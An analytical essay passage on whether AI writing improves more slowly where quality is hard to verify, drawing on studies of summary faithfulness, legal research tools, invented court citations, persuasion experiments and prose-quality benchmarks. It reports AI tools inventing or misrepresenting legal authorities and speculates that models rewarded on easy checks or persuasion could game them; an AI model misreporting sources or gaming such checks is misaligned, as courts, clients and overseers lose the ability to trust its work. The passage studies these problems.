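Judging whether a summary is faithful, meaning that it says only what its source supports, can get much harder as the source gets longer. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word article takes about two minutes to read, while a novel of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 English words, takes five hours. Checking 30 claims after one reading of the novel brings the reading time down to ten minutes per claim, but the reader must remember the details or find them again.

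The effort of checking also depends on the claim. If a summary says that the heroine meets her brother in Vienna, one passage can confirm it. If they never meet there, the checker may have to search the whole book to be sure. The same is true of "she never forgives him", even if it is correct. Unsupported claims therefore take the most effort to check, because the checker has to establish that no passage supports them.

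*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B summarized short Wikipedia texts (1,000 to 8,000 tokens), GPT-4 judged 79% to 87% of the summary sentences faithful. Faithfulness didn't fall as the texts got longer. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current models.

They also look worse when one counts whole summaries. If 85% of sentences are faithful and errors are independent, only 61% of three-sentence summaries contain no error. Human raters who give one verdict per summary can miss a single bad sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five LLM judges had flagged at least one sentence. A manual review suggested that the judges were right more often than the raw disagreement implies, though they also overstated how many summaries were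 partly unfaithful. The 99% faithfulness figure for Instruct Davinci's news summaries came from one verdict per summary, so it may be too high.

Evidence on scientific sources is limited. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 AI summaries of clinical trials from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful) on six aspects. Unsupported claims had the lowest average score, 1.55. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29 because numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. The low score for unsupported claims fits the idea that models do worst where checking takes the most work. The numerical errors fit it less well, because it is easy to compare a number with the trial report.

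Science summaries also show that faithfulness to the source differs from truth. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries were generally more factual than those of five language models. The exception was SciNews, a collection of news reports on research papers, when the check allowed only the paper as evidence. Human writers had added background to help readers, such as explanations of technical terms, which counted as unsupported. Their scores recovered once the check allowed outside knowledge. Models more often added things they had made up. A reward based only on the source would teach a model to leave out both kinds of addition. A fairer check would take more work because it would have to establish which additions are true.

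Book summaries have much higher error rates. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports faithfulness scores between 0.151 and 0.674 for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. Sentences that matched none of the book's key facts were especially unreliable, most of all in narratives. Newer models may do better, but confirming this would require expensive checks. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work suggesting that human evaluations of long summaries aren't reproducible, and notes that studies disagree about whether LLM judges' ratings match people's.

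*LongNovel* (2026) tests how well models detect errors in summaries of novels. So that nobody had to summarize a whole book at once, the team divided 29 Chinese novels into parts of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. For each part, one person wrote a summary and two others revised it. Language models then inserted errors of known types into some of the summaries, while other errors arose naturally in AI summaries. When two people checked 204 of the test summaries, their agreement on which contained errors was 0.902. However, they could compare each faulty summary with a correct one, which is much easier than checking a new summary of a new novel without a correct version.

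Error rates therefore rise with the effort of checking between short articles and books, but not between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, where reading time grew eightfold and faithfulness stayed about the same. Even the difference in error rates between articles and books could have other explanations. Longer sources are harder to summarize as well as to check, and good summaries of whole books are probably much rarer in training data than summaries of news articles. The studies also used different models and scoring methods.

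Developers could test these explanations by training a model to give a page reference for every claim. Checking would then take a minute instead of hours, but the book would be just as long and human summaries just as scarce. If faithfulness improved much faster with the references than without them, the time needed for checking would be the better explanation.

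## Legal and policy writing: checkable citations and disputed judgment

Lawyers already supply the kind of reference that would make a book summary easier to check. A legal memo, which advises a client or colleague on a legal question, cites a case or statute for almost every statement about the law. But looking up the citations doesn't show whether the advice is good. Consider an extract from an imaginary memo:

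> Ms Ortiz's landlord wants to evict her for paying rent late. He accepted late payments for 14 months, and under *Doyle v. Marsh* a landlord who does that gives up the right to evict for lateness. She has a strong defence, so she should go to trial rather than accept his offer of $8,000 to move out.

The table gives rough estimates of what each check would take, for a lawyer who charges $300 an hour.

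| Question | How to check it | Cost | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does *Doyle v. Marsh* exist? | Look it up in a database | Less than a cent | Seconds |
| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, a tool that tracks what later courts did to a case | A few dollars | Minutes |
| Does it support the rule? | Read the court's opinion | $150 | Half an hour |
| Is the analysis complete? | Read the lease and repeat the research | $1,800 | A day or more |
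| Is the advice wise? | Ask an experienced housing lawyer, then wait for the court | $300 for the opinion, thousands for the trial | A year or more, if the answer ever comes |

Checking whether the memo is complete takes a lot of work because nothing in it shows what was left out. The lease might contain a clause that lets the landlord accept late rent without giving up any rights, and a reader would not find that clause by studying *Doyle v. Marsh*.

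The last question may have no observable answer. Suppose staying in her home is worth $20,000 to Ms Ortiz and a trial would cost her $5,000. If her chance of winning is 60%, a trial is worth 0.6 × $20,000 − $5,000 = $7,000, and she should take the landlord's $8,000. If it is 75%, a trial is worth $10,000 and she should refuse. She could easily win or lose in either case, so one verdict wouldn't show which estimate was right. Telling 60% from 75% would take roughly 40 similar trials. And if she accepts the money, nobody will learn what the court would have decided.

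In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) similarly explains that lawyers can find a fake case with a database and an overturned one with a citator, but recognizing a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows both the client and the case. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) adds that the hardest legal tasks to evaluate also tend to be those where AI would change the profession most.

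### Invented citations

The surviving version of the verification thesis is about progress, so it predicts that errors near the top of the table will disappear first. Invented cases fit this prediction poorly. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls expecting the publicity to stop many other professionals from making the same mistake.

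Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. The legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Hicks notes that more than 800 decisions involve licensed lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee's separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

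These totals count court decisions, so they don't measure how often filings contain errors. Charlotin's database grew by about 5.3 decisions a day between late December and early May, and by about 5.1 a day from then to October. Meanwhile, more lawyers were using AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings also became more common, invented citations may have become rarer per filing. The database can't confirm this because it leaves out filings without errors, and because courts may rule months after a filing.

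Still, a check that takes seconds should have prevented nearly all of these cases. Pretraining is part of the explanation. A citation has a fixed format, with a case name, volume, page and year, and a model that has learned the format can fill it with plausible names and numbers. Famous decisions appear in the training text often enough for the model to learn their correct citations, but an obscure decision may appear once or never.

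Someone also has to run the check. Since 2024, the non-profit Free Law Project has offered developers a free service that compares the citations in a whole brief with more than 18 million in its database. An AI company could use such a service to reward real citations during training, or let the model look up cases while it writes. If it does neither, the person filing the document has to run the check. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, 60% of the US cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Lawyers do know, but skipping the check saves them time, while the court and the other side spend time finding the error. Penalties range from a warning to suspension, so the consequences of getting caught are hard to predict.

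Even courts have failed to check citations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose order, issued after a law clerk used generative AI, cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. In October 2026, an appeals court threw out the judge's later injunction and ordered the case transferred to another judge. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that at least one state has responded to such errors by changing its court rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist.

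The persistence of invented cases is therefore only weak evidence against the verification thesis, which concerns the checks developers use in training. It does show that even an easy check does little if the people who could run it don't.

Court records also give a distorted picture of which errors are common. Legal Reader reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. But invented cases are much easier to catch than the other errors. For example, if courts and opponents noticed 90% of the invented cases and only 20% of the misrepresented ones, misrepresented cases would be more than twice as common as invented ones.

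### Does the case support the point?

Companies that sell legal research tools tried to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a legal database and adds the documents it finds to the model's prompt before the model answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three such tools on 202 questions that were publicly registered in advance. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and answers without the necessary citations as incomplete.

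| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 18% | 175 words |

Another grader re-graded 48 answers without seeing the first verdicts and agreed with 85.4% of them. Kappa was 0.77, compared with an average of 0.41 for the experts who judged short stories. So although deciding whether a case supports a statement is slow, it is fairly reliable.

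A database lookup would have missed many of the errors. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. U.S.* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, although the court had held the opposite. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read and understand the source to notice them. They also note that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would never invent a citation. A model trained only to cite real cases could similarly learn to cite them whether or not they are relevant.

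An easy check may have made errors harder to find in Westlaw's tool. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's citator had flagged. If so, the filter left the overruled rule in the answer and removed the citation that could have helped a reader find the error.

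Length explains part of the difference between the tools, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, about 26% of 350-word answers would contain at least one error. The figure for Westlaw's tool was 33%, so it was probably also less accurate per word.

Magesh and colleagues tested these products between March and May 2024, and newer versions may do much better. The errors occurred in every category of question, from difficult legal interpretation to facts a reader could check in a minute, such as who wrote a court's opinion.

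### From correct citations to a complete analysis

Randomized trials come closer to evaluating a whole memo, though they test people working with AI rather than AI alone. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), gave some law students GPT-4 and graded everyone's work blind. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

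*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, a RAG tool for lawyers. The 127 students completed six assignments, such as a client email, a contract and a legal memo. Each student was randomly assigned to do two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

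Both tools improved quality in four of the six assignments. LawNext (2025) reports preliminary gains of about 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. The improvement was mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with one clear gain when students had to focus on a single document supplied by the researchers, which makes answers relatively easy to check.

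Students' work contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and 3 when they used Vincent AI. Each of the 127 students did two assignments with each tool, so the rates were about one per 23 assignments and one per 85. Vincent AI's access to legal sources probably helped, but o1-preview still improved overall quality more. A tool can therefore lead to fewer of the errors that are easiest to check and still improve the work less overall.

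The contrast with GPT-4 suggests that AI's help with legal writing improved between the two model generations, even though only slow expert grading could show it. The two trials used different assignments, so they can't establish a precise rate of improvement. A defender of the verification thesis could also attribute the gain to generalization from mathematics and code, on which developers train reasoning models heavily. The trial can't test this explanation because o1-preview differs from GPT-4 in other ways.

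AI assistance doesn't help everyone equally. In a later trial that Schwarcz discusses in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising their work with AI. The model may have pulled their prose towards the average of what it had learned to imitate.

Newer benchmarks test whether a model can do the whole job by itself. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tests models on long assignments in which they must search a client's files and produce a document. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, and a model passes only if it meets every required criterion. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks, taking about 22 minutes and costing about $51 per task. GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%.

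These scores may understate the quality of the work. A model that met each of a task's 50 criteria 95% of the time would meet all 50 only about 8% of the time. But Harvey chose the strict standard because a lawyer who misses one deadline or one clause in 50 may lose the case. Harvey averaged the verdicts of several LLM judges on each run, but Grupen and colleagues don't say how often those verdicts matched a lawyer's.

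A rubric can also be too lenient. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells a competing product, argues that a memo can satisfy a list of yes/no criteria and still have failings that an experienced attorney would see at once. Hicks describes such failings in a Harvey test of AI-written briefs, where even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they could have contested or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

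Models can improve on such rubrics quickly. In August 2026, Harvey announced that it had post-trained the open model Kimi K3 and nearly doubled the number of held-out tasks it passed. The gain was nine percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 10% to 19%. On a separate set of contract tasks, the gain was only two points, from about 10% to 12%. The trained model also did much better than the original on legal benchmarks from two other companies, so it is less likely that the model had merely learned to satisfy Harvey's graders. These are Harvey's own figures, and no independent lawyers have confirmed that the trained model's documents are more useful.

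It is hard to tell which side of the debate this result supports. An expert who writes a rubric gives the developer a way to check answers, but also tells the developer what a good answer contains. The expert's time is expensive, while using an LLM judge to apply the rubric costs little. If rubrics written for some tasks improve a model on many others, checking could end up costing quite little per improved document.

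### Questions without a settled answer

None of these studies compares tasks that are easy to check with otherwise similar tasks that are hard to check. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools, who all taught contract law from the same casebook, supplied 40 questions of the kind students ask during office hours. Some questions were about the content of a case, statute or legal doctrine. Others were about hypothetical disputes or policy, where good answers can reach opposite conclusions.

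The professors wrote answers, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook. In 2,918 blind comparisons, professors chose the answer they would rather give a student, and they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. They marked 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

The advantage hardly shrank as the questions became harder to check. Gemini won 77.2% of comparisons on recalling cases and statutes and 74.2% on hypothetical disputes. NotebookLM won 76.8% and 72.7%. Results for policy questions fell between those two figures for each. We would expect a bigger drop if models were much weaker wherever answers are hard to verify.

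But these figures compare models with professors. If both got worse on difficult questions, the win rate could stay the same. The answers were also short, and no one had to live with the consequences of a bad one. Choosing what to tell a student is different from advising Ms Ortiz to reject $8,000.

Unexpectedly, the professors agreed most on policy. Two professors who saw the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, chose the same one about 65% of the time on hypothetical disputes, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. The 65% is only slightly above chance, since two professors who each chose Gemini's answer at random 74% of the time would agree on 62% of pairs. On policy, the same calculation gives at most 65%, so the 77% is better evidence that the professors shared a standard. They may have agreed about what a well-reasoned policy argument looks like, which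 is easier to judge than whether the policy would work.

Salinas and colleagues used an LLM judge, Llama-4 Maverick, to extend the comparison to newer models. The judge agreed with the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, with other recent models close behind, and the researchers conclude that the gap between AI and the instructors has grown. That would be evidence of continued progress on questions without a single right answer. But they had checked the judge only against professors' verdicts on two older models, and longer answers tended to win in the professors' comparisons. New human judgments of the newer answers would make the conclusion much stronger.

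Grading exams raises the same difficulty. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that AI grades sometimes matched a professor's nearly as closely as the professor's own second grading did. Eric Posner, a co-author, doesn't think an objective grade exists. If he is right, an AI grader can be as consistent as a professor, but no one can say which grade was right.

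OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of professional work. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, including law. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average. *GDPval* found that models were improving roughly linearly and that the best were approaching the experts' quality. Steady progress on reports, memos and similar documents is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difficulty of judging quality prevents progress. But the overall trend combines many kinds of work, so it doesn't show whether legal tasks improved more slowly than tasks with a correct answer.

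Overall, the evidence doesn't show AI performance declining steadily from citations to judgment. Commercial tools made errors even on simple facts, while professors liked AI answers to policy questions nearly as much as AI answers about cases. The very low scores on Harvey's benchmark suggest that completeness is a weakness, but the length of the assignments may explain those scores as much as the difficulty of checking, since a longer assignment gives a model more chances to fail, however easy the failures are to detect.

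### How much legal text is public?

The argument that writing has plenty of data but few easy checks fits some legal documents much better than others. Judgments and statutes are mostly public. In the United States, even briefs and other filings in federal cases are available through a single electronic system. State courts handle the vast majority of cases, and Hicks notes that their filings are harder to collect. Free Law Project has state court opinions, but in November 2026 it was still preparing to add filings from five states.

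The documents that record lawyers' private judgment are much harder to obtain. Confidentiality protects a law firm's advice to its clients, and companies rarely publish the drafts they exchange while negotiating. Some final contracts are public because US companies have to include important ones in their reports to investors. But a final contract doesn't show, for example, that the buyer first asked for a five-year guarantee, accepted two years and got a lower price in return. A model trained on final contracts can imitate their language without learning what to give up in a negotiation.

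Models trained on public filings also learn to present weak cases confidently, because lawyers write briefs to convince a judge. In a private memo, the same lawyer might call the case weak and advise the client to settle. Reported judgments are selective too, since a dispute that settles early usually leaves no judgment. Training text therefore contains many arguments for fighting on and relatively few honest explanations of why someone shouldn't.

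In law, it is difficult to separate the effect of plentiful data from the effect of easy checking. Court filings are plentiful and full of citations that a program can look up, while confidential advice is scarce and outsiders can't check it. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, quality improved mainly in litigation tasks and not in the one transactional task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement. Either effect could be used to explain that result, but neither explains it very well, because standard non-disclosure agreements are easy to find online and fairly easy to check against a list of clauses. Perhaps the students' agreements were already good enough that AI could add little.

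A model doesn't always need more text. In the experiment with law professors, NotebookLM had access to the casebook, but it won only 42% of its comparisons with Gemini on questions that the casebook answered, compared with 40% overall. Gemini had probably learned enough contract law in pretraining for short answers. To test whether private documents help, a law firm could train one copy of a model on its old memos and another on the same amount of public text, then have lawyers compare new memos from both without knowing which model wrote them. Keeping the graders and the grading time the same would isolate the effect of the data.

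### Policy advice and persuasion

Policy documents raise the same problems as legal analysis, and they also make forecasts. Suppose a brief recommends a lower speed limit in a town where road accidents injure ten people a year, and the change would prevent a fifth of those injuries. Accident numbers vary so much by chance that the town would need about 18 years of records before the change and 18 after to detect the difference reliably. Eighteen similar towns that pooled their records could detect it with one year before and one year after, if nothing else affected their roads. Even then, residents could disagree about whether the safety was worth the longer journeys.

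Governments seldom publish internal drafts with officials' corrections, so outsiders can rarely judge the quality of AI-written advice at this stage. Evidence reviews are easier to examine because their sources are public. But the comparison of AI-written literature reviews showed that LLM judges can give high scores to polished writing and overlook whether the literature supports the claims.

Competitive debate is a quicker way to judge policy arguments. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) report that expert debate coaches preferred the arguments and evidence assembled by their system, DeepDebater. The coaches' preference is a measure of how well the system argues. Debate teams have to argue both for and against the same proposal, so winning a debate doesn't show whether the proposal is sound.

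Persuasiveness is much easier to measure than soundness. Researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after they read a text or have a conversation, then compare how much different persuaders changed it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used this method in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than these experts, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn a £1,000 bonus.

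AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children. Donations are about as clear a check as writing can have, because no one has to judge whether the appeal was well written.

AI has surpassed experts at persuasion, which is easy to measure, and this fits the verification thesis. But the experiments don't show that measurement caused the advance. They compare finished systems with people, and don't test whether training on persuasion scores made those systems persuasive. The advantage probably doesn't require such training either, since Hackenburg and colleagues trace it to the amount of information that AI can produce quickly. When they limited an AI to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching.

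These results come from conversations, so they may not carry over to a written brief that a minister reads alone. But if including more information also makes briefs more persuasive, a developer who used persuasion as a reward would encourage longer lists of claims, and false claims would be penalized only if readers noticed them. A more persuasive brief could also take longer to verify, because it would contain more claims to check.

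## Has the quality of AI prose stopped improving?

AI can be more persuasive than experts, yet some of the people who build and use language models complain that the models write badly. The complaints often merge the claims that AI prose is poor, that it has stopped improving, and that it has got worse. Whether the prose is good is a separate question from whether it is improving. If successive models' essays scored 2, 3 and 4 out of 10, for example, their prose would be poor but improving.

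The surviving version of the verification thesis predicts that AI prose will improve slowly once models have learned most of what human examples can teach them. Poor prose doesn't confirm this prediction, because the prose could still be improving quickly. A decline in quality would go beyond what the thesis predicts, which is only slow improvement.

### What the critics claim

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models and wrote the RLHF textbook mentioned earlier, argued in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* (2025) that models occasionally produce a great sentence but rarely several in a row. He blamed the way companies train models and the markets those companies serve. He didn't expect even a project devoted to writing to come close to the best human writers within a few years, but he saw no fundamental obstacle in the longer run.

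In *I wrote an AI textbook* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert gives a different verdict on each of three kinds of writing. He calls models "genuinely horrible" at long technical texts, saying they can get a sentence right but fill a whole chapter with confusing wording and random conceptual errors. He describes long non-fiction as stagnant. He thinks the field is "going backwards" on inspiring prose, as developers refine models into tools rather than conversational assistants.

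He seems to use "stagnant" to mean slow, since he also says that models have got "a bit better" as writing assistants over the last few years. He is comparing writing with coding and mathematics, where he saw models go from okay to superhuman, and with his own expectations. When he started the book in 2024, he feared that models would make it obsolete before it came out. AI wrote well under 1% of it, and he estimates that models can save an author only 10% to 20% of the effort. As an expert, he could spot conceptual errors that most readers would miss. But he doesn't report a blind comparison of the same chapter written by old and new models, so his experience is better evidence of how well models write than of how fast they have improved.

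Sun also writes mainly about how good AI prose is rather than whether it is still improving. She says models write badly because good writing is hard to evaluate, companies have other priorities, and good writing requires experience of real life. She recalls a guess by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that even GPT-7 might only produce the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem".

Altman himself made the clearest claim of decline. At a town hall in January 2026, someone raised complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his answer: "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that he hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5. Wilkins's *Sam Altman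 Says Oops* cites a reviewer who also noticed a flatter tone and worse translations, and who found that GPT-5.2 lost track of details and contradicted itself in long documents, so the decline may have extended beyond style.

### Which measurements could detect stagnation?

A fair test would compare successive models on the same kind of writing, with judges who don't know which model wrote what. Blind votes by the public come close. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* explains, a visitor to an arena site reads two answers to one prompt, each by a different model, and picks a winner or declares a draw. The site then calculates ratings much as developers fit a reward model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by d points has this chance of winning a vote:

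P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the creative writing board that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 1,525 points and the sixth model had 1,501. Under the rating formula, that gap gives the leader only a 53% chance of beating the sixth model. The top models are mostly rivals of about the same age, so the small gap isn't evidence of stagnation. Measuring progress would require comparing a company's new model with its old one on the same board.

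Even then, noisy voting can hide progress. Suppose every story by a new model is better than every story by its predecessor. The new model will lead by 382 points if voters recognize the better story 90% of the time, but by only 70 points if they recognize it 60% of the time. A small rise in creative writing ratings and a large rise in coding ratings could therefore reflect equal improvements.

If a new model showed no lead after thousands of votes, that would be good evidence that the qualities voters notice had stopped improving. Voters may not notice much about long non-fiction, since few people will read two chapters to cast one vote. Visitors also choose the prompts, so the prompts change and two pairs of models almost never receive the same one.

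Public votes can rank models differently from tests with right answers. *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 led an index of objective benchmarks but fell outside the top five on most of the arena's leaderboards, which are based on public votes. These leaderboards included code, so this difference wasn't specific to prose.

Expert comparisons come closer to measuring literary quality, but most cover only one point in time. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), for example, 28 expert writers and 131 lay readers compared excerpts by people with excerpts by models. Separate experiments can't be combined to show a trend. In 2023, stories by language models passed far fewer of the experts' creativity tests than *New Yorker* stories did, while readers in Tutone's 2026 experiment rated AI stories as highly as human ones. These results don't establish rapid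 progress, because the readers, the human stories and the scales were all different.

Mirowski and colleagues write that the apparent creative writing skills of new models are improving. The experiment they describe used models fine-tuned on the works of particular writers, so it shows the effect of extra training rather than the improvement from one standard model to the next.

A better test would be affordable. Experts could judge stories by five generations of models, mixed in random order. At the $20 per judgment that Chakrabarty's team paid, three opinions on each of 40 stories per generation would cost $12,000. Expert judgment is expensive for training, which may need millions of scores, but this test of whether training worked would need only 600.

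LLM-judged benchmarks track many models, and some show large gains. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, each model answers 32 prompts three times, according to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*. An LLM judge grades the answers with a rubric and also compares them in pairs to produce ratings. LLM Stats lists Grok-4.1 Thinking first with about 1,722 points. EVY's *Best LLMs for writing* (2026), a page by a company that sells a writing tool, lists Claude Opus 4.7 first in April 2026 with 2,216. On the usual rating scale, a lead of about 494 points means winning about 94% of comparisons.

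Subtracting one figure from the other is unreliable, because both are second-hand and may come from different versions of the judge or the scale. Even with a fixed judge, higher ratings would show only that the models' writing fits that judge's preferences better. In *LLM Review* (2026), larger models earned higher scores from an LLM judge, but their novelty scores, which a program calculated by fixed rules, stayed about level, so the same stories could count as progress or stagnation depending on the measure.

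A program can also look for words that are typical of AI. In NC-Bench's *AI-ism word frequency*, where a higher score apparently means fewer such words, GPT-4o scored about 3%, GPT-5 62.5%, GPT-5.1 49.9% and GPT-5.2 57.5%. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 and far better than GPT-4o, yet users found its prose hard to read, so a model can avoid these words and still write sentences that are hard to follow.

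Developers' reports in 2026 are mixed. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 mentioned better technical writing in one version, according to Search Engine Journal, but Altman later conceded that the writing had suffered. Harvey reported that further training nearly doubled the number of legal tasks its model passed. Such reports can show stagnation only if a company runs the same writing test on each new model and publishes the results even when they are bad.

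The steady improvement reported in *GDPval* is probably the most relevant trend. It is evidence against a general halt up to 2025, though it doesn't cover literary prose or whole textbooks. The claim of decline has good support for one step, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.2, because OpenAI conceded it, but this doesn't show that AI prose in general has stopped improving.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

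In May 2026, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize seemed to offer a different kind of test. The prize is for unpublished fiction, and its judges read the stories without knowing who wrote them. The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026) describes how readers and then a panel chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty cut 7,806 entries to 200, then to 25, and then to five regional winners. The magazine *Granta* published the five stories on 12 May.

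Readers soon accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", of being AI-written. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reproduces a post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick called the result "a Turing Test of sorts" and wrote that the story looked "100% AI generated". The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026) recounts that Mollick had run the story through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Other people then tested the remaining winners, and Pangram flagged one story as entirely AI-written and another as partly AI-written.

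The evidence from style was weak. Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* reports that another detector, QuillBot, found a "zero percent likelihood" that a machine had written Nazir's story. Pangram's reasons included a list of three smells, "damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa", which it treated as a common AI pattern, but human writers also group things in threes, and models learned the habit from them. *Granta*'s publisher asked Claude, which also said the story looked AI-written, but a chatbot's opinion isn't a tested method of detection.

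Kejera (2026) argues in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that AI detectors are unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. But a Pangram researcher told Scroll.in that no winning story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. That makes it less likely that the detector is just reacting to the kind of story this prize favours, though it can't show how any particular author worked.

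Nazir denied the accusation. He told *The Observer* that a chronic health condition makes long periods at a desk difficult, so he dictates nearly everything to his phone and then edits it lightly. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on the writers' assurances. Its director-general said that giving unpublished stories to a detector raised concerns about consent and ownership, and that no detector was infallible (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*).

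The foundation then spent a month examining drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and discussed the creative process with all five winners. In June, it announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) that it was satisfied that AI had not written the stories. Nazir later won the overall prize. The foundation had a stake in the outcome because it was reviewing its own competition, but drafts and time stamps are much more direct evidence of how someone wrote a story than the story's resemblance to AI prose.

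If the foundation is right, the dispute shows that readers and detectors can mistake human writing for AI writing, but it isn't evidence about the quality of AI writing. Proof that the writer had used AI would have shown that a person could use it, with an unknown amount of prompting, selection and editing, to produce one story that a panel liked, but not whether newer models write better than older ones.

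Proving who wrote Jamir Nazir's winning story wouldn't settle whether the judges chose well, because a person can write a formulaic story. At least seven people read each winning story, and in Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), Doughty calls Nazir's "poetic and deeply moving". Many readers online found the prose formulaic, but they knew about the accusation of AI use, which may have affected what they noticed. Giving the same shortlist to a second panel before anyone announced a result would better test the judges' reliability.

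The accusations have made literary judging more work, since organizers now have to investigate how a story was written as well as judge its quality. The Indian Express' *AI scandal fallout* (2026) reports that the foundation postponed the opening of its 2027 prize until January while it reviews its rules. In November, the Caine Prize for African Writing cleared the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza of similar allegations and announced new safeguards (Mutsaka, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, 2026).

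### Hard to check or just neglected?

If prose has improved more slowly than code, the verification thesis would attribute the gap to prose being harder to check. Sun reports that researchers and others most often blame the difficulty of evaluation, but she came to think it might be the easiest to overcome of the three obstacles she discusses. One worker who evaluated writing for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had to count exclamation marks to assess tone and grade fan fiction for "factuality", which are easy checks but measure the wrong things. Sun says companies could pay people with better judgment to write the criteria.

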